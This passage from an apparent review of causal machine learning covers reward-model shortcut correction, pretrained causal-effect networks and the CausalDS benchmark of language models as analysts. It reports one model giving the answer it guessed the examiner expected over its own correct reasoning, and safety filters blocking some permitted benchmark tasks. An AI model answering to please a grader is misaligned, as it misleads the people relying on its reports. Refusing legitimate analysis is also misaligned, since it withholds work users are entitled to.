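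In the POVID dataset, a reward model given no images picked the better answer 99.5% of the time. POVID's bad answers were good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often described things the question hadn't asked about. A model could therefore identify the bad answer by its irrelevant details. Length explains only a little of this, because accuracy without images stayed high when the good and bad answers had the same average length.

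To correct the problem, Li and colleagues train a second reward model at the same time, without images. If L is the main model's loss on an example and L_text is the loss of the text-only model, the example gets the weight

L_text / (L + L_text).

Suppose the main model's loss on an example is 0.5. If the example is easy for the text-only model, with a loss of 0.1, the example's weight is 0.17. If it is hard, with a loss of 1.5, the weight is 0.75. Training then concentrates on examples that require the image. The developers discard the text-only model after training, so the correction adds no computation when the reward model is in use.

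With this correction, average accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar one fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The corrected reward models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers in all nine comparisons on other tasks. Unlike invariance penalties, the method needs only one training environment, but its users must know in advance what kind of shortcut to expect. In this case, the shortcut was to use only the text.

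### Networks trained on simulated causal models

A different kind of pretraining teaches a network to estimate causal effects. Normally, an analyst who wants to know how a treatment affects an outcome has to choose a method and fit it to each new data set. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reviews networks that estimate the effect from a new data set in a single pass, without retraining. The first such networks include Do-PFN and CausalPFN.

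Training repeats four steps a very large number of times:

1. Draw a random SCM, and choose which of its variables will be the features, the treatment and the outcome.
2. Generate a table of observational data from it, with one row per simulated person. Each row contains the person's features, the treatment received and the outcome.
3. Replace the assignment for the treatment with a fixed value, as in do(T := 1), and compute the resulting outcomes. This gives the true effect of the treatment, which the table does not contain.
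4. Show the network the table and a new person's features, and ask for a probability distribution over the causal quantity. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability (or density) that the network gave to the true answer. Adjust the network to reduce this loss.

Simulation is essential because real data never contain the outcomes of both treating and not treating the same person at the same time.

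An analyst gives the trained network a real table and the features of the people of interest. Without changing its weights, the network uses attention layers to compare each of these people with the rows of the table. It outputs a distribution over the effect, whose mean can serve as the estimate.

The loss in step 4 is lowest on average when the network gives the Bayesian answer. This is the average of the answers from every SCM that the simulator can produce, weighted by how often the simulator produces each SCM and how well that SCM fits the table. The simulator therefore contains the causal assumptions that an analyst would otherwise have to state.

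In the two-treatment example from the section on reinforcement learning, arm 1's success rate was 0.2 higher in the logs, but only because doctors gave it to the mild cases. Switching everyone from arm 0 to arm 1 would lower the success rate by 0.2. If the simulator never produces hidden confounders, an ideal network will estimate the effect as +0.2, and the estimate's uncertainty will shrink as the table grows.

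Now suppose that the simulator produces two SCMs equally often: the true one, and one in which doctors chose the arm by coin toss and arm 1 really is better. Both imply the same distribution of tables, so no table is evidence for one over the other. An ideal network will assign 50% probability to each of +0.2 and −0.2, however many rows the table has. If the simulator produced the second SCM nine times as often as the first, the network would assign 90% probability to the wrong answer.

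The early models handle confounding differently. CausalPFN's simulator produces only SCMs in which adjusting for the recorded features removes confounding. As the table grows, the ideal estimate provably approaches the truth if and only if the effect is identifiable in the simulated SCMs. Do-PFN's simulator also produces SCMs with hidden confounders, so that the network can express the resulting uncertainty. CausalFM has separate versions for ordinary adjustment, instrumental variables and front-door adjustment, and the user has to know which applies.

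### Tests of causal foundation models

Stith and colleagues compared these three models with standard methods on two data sets based on a well-known study of job training. The features and the records of who received training were real, but a fitted model generated the outcomes, so the true effects were known. By design, there were no hidden confounders.

| Method | Error in the average effect, first data set | Error in the average effect, second data set | Typical running time |
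|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate outcome models for the two groups | 28% | 4% | 1,803 seconds |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% | not reported |

CausalPFN was competitive with carefully tuned standard methods and about as good as the best of them at estimating effects for individuals. Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated average effects close to zero. There were no hidden confounders, as CausalPFN assumes, so Do-PFN had no advantage from allowing for them. But this can't explain CausalFM's results, because the researchers used the version that also assumes no hidden confounders.

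The difference in speed is real but depends on tuning time. Stith and colleagues allowed 900 seconds to tune each component of the standard methods, which accounts for nearly all of the 1,803 seconds.

Other studies they review found that some of these networks underestimate confounding, apparently because their simulators rarely produce much of it. The networks can also give wrong estimates if the table includes a variable that the treatment affects. Newer versions accept partial knowledge of the causal graph as an input, which improves their estimates and makes some of the assumptions explicit again.

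### Does better prediction give better effect estimates?

Some pretrained networks for tables only predict missing values in a column and were never trained on interventions. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two of them, TabPFN and Mitra, improve standard estimates of causal effects.

These estimates depend on two predictions: the probability π(X) that a person with features X receives the treatment, and the expected outcomes μ₁(X) with treatment and μ₀(X) without it. If A is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, one standard method averages

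μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + A·(Y − μ₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − A)·(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − π(X))

over everyone in the data. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it for errors in the predicted outcomes. With enough data, the result is right if either π or the pair μ₁ and μ₀ is right, so the method is called doubly robust. A related method that uses the same predictions produced the results below.

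In the first set of simulations, four variables influenced both treatment and outcome, and each table had 200, 1,200 or 5,000 rows. When the relationships were simple, ordinary regression had an average bias of 0.3%, compared with 1% to 2% for the pretrained networks. When the tables contained only distorted versions of the four variables, the relationships were hard to learn. In that setting, the pretrained networks had an average bias below 10%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 90% to 91% of the time. The best conventional method, a combination of ten flexible models, had a bias of 15%, and its intervals contained the true effect 66% of the time.

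The pretrained networks were also less reliable when they made predictions for people whose rows they had already been given. With 200 rows and simple relationships, TabPFN's intervals then contained the true effect only 66% of the time. Weckstein and colleagues think it had memorised who received the treatment. If π is near 1 for everyone treated and near 0 for everyone else, all the weights in the formula are close to 1 and no longer correct for differences between the groups. The usual remedy is to split the data and predict each person's values from other people's rows.

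Better prediction therefore did lead to better effect estimates, but the simulations had no hidden confounding, which better prediction alone can't correct.

### Language models as causal analysts

A language model can work more like a human analyst, by reading about a problem, deciding what the data can show and writing code to estimate it. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests all these steps. Each problem starts from a random SCM, which generates a data table. A language model turns the SCM into a realistic story. The tested model receives the story and the table, and can run code on a computer without internet access.

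In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil influences both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The tasks fall into three groups:

- Associations: predicting an outcome, or measuring how two variables are related.
- Interventions: drawing the causal graph, deciding whether an effect is identifiable, choosing which variables to adjust for, and estimating the average effect.
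- Counterfactuals: estimating the effect on those who actually received the treatment, or how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

Some questions cannot be answered from the graph and data, and the correct response is to say so. Some tables make estimation harder by replacing important variables with several noisy measurements and including the true values for only a small share of the rows.

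A program marks every answer against the hidden SCM. For tasks with a definite answer, including those where the model should abstain, it records the pass rate. The error of a single estimate is |estimate − truth| / (1 + |truth|). The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth, with the sum divided by 1 + |truth|. If the true effect is 0.42, an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 gets a penalty of 3.5, while the wider interval from 0 to 1 gets 0.7. A combined score weights these results by the number of tasks of each type.

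Leban and colleagues ran 12 models three times on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in proportions based partly on published studies, and the hard exam has 200 tasks with more difficult graphs and noisier measurements. These are the results for six models, where a lower combined score is better:

| Model | Pass rate, realistic | Combined score, realistic | Pass rate, hard | Combined score, hard |
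|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.21 | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.27 | 73.0% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 0.28 | 83.9% | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.29 | 85.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.56 | 69.0% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 0.66 | 47.4% | 1.59 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on both exams and used the fewest words and the least code. It came only fourth on the hard exam's combined score because its intervals were poor. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate on the realistic exam would probably have been higher if its safety filters had not blocked some of the tasks.

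### The hardest cases

The models made only three mistakes in drawing the causal graph across 10,800 graded answers. This task tests reading more than causal discovery, because the stories state what causes what.

Deciding whether an effect is identifiable was much harder. The most common error was to claim that an instrument identifies the average effect. In the irrigation story, the subsidy is an instrument, but it identifies only the effect on farms whose irrigation it changes. Seven of the 12 models wrongly treated the average effect as identifiable in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so by assuming a linear relationship that the story never mentions. Many analysts make such assumptions, but they should state them. Kimi K2.6 worked out the distinction, then guessed that the examiner would expect the other answer.

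Some models made the opposite mistake when front-door adjustment was possible. They detected a hidden confounder and did not estimate the effect, although the data included a mediator that was enough to identify it. On 30 tasks of this kind in the hard exam, the average pass rate was 41%. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% and Gemma 4 26B passed 4%.

Noisy measurements affected estimates more than decisions. GPT-6 Astra's median error on the hard exam was 0.06 with the mildest noise and 0.33 with the most severe. Every model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred close to the true value but too narrow.

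### Causal reasoning or recall

Researchers disagree about whether such successes reflect causal reasoning. Sceptics have called language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text without reasoning. A model can output that smoking causes cancer because this claim appears many times in its training data, which may also include published exam questions.

CausalDS is good evidence against the simplest version of this view. Its stories and data are new, and no existing text contains the size of an effect that a hidden SCM has just generated. Some of the stories include well-known causal pairs, so Leban and colleagues also changed the story and variable names while keeping everything else the same, and the results were stable. Recalled facts about the world also can't explain GPT-6 Astra's results on the hard exam, where it recognised every unanswerable question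 and less than 1% of its abstentions were wrong.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the pattern of errors. Many models identify the instrument correctly but then apply the standard method for instruments to a question it can't answer. Leban and colleagues read the working of eight leading models and found that, in 61% of wrong answers to tasks with a definite answer, the mistake was already in the model's first stated plan. We would expect this from models that match problems to familiar methods without checking whether the methods apply. But human students make the same mistake, so it doesn't prove that the models can't reason causally.

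Changing the story in an exam question tests whether a model is recalling facts, but not whether it is recalling methods. A model that has learned from textbooks when front-door adjustment works, and correctly applies the rule to a new graph, is using both recall and reasoning. The theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model doesn't resolve the question either, because it concerns agents that do well after a large set of interventions, and these exams don't test for that ability.

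CausalDS also makes the task easier by removing stories with implausible causal links, so general knowledge rarely conflicts with the graph. A harder test would use stories in which familiar causes have unfamiliar effects. To answer correctly, a model would then have to work from the stated graph instead of relying on what usually causes what.
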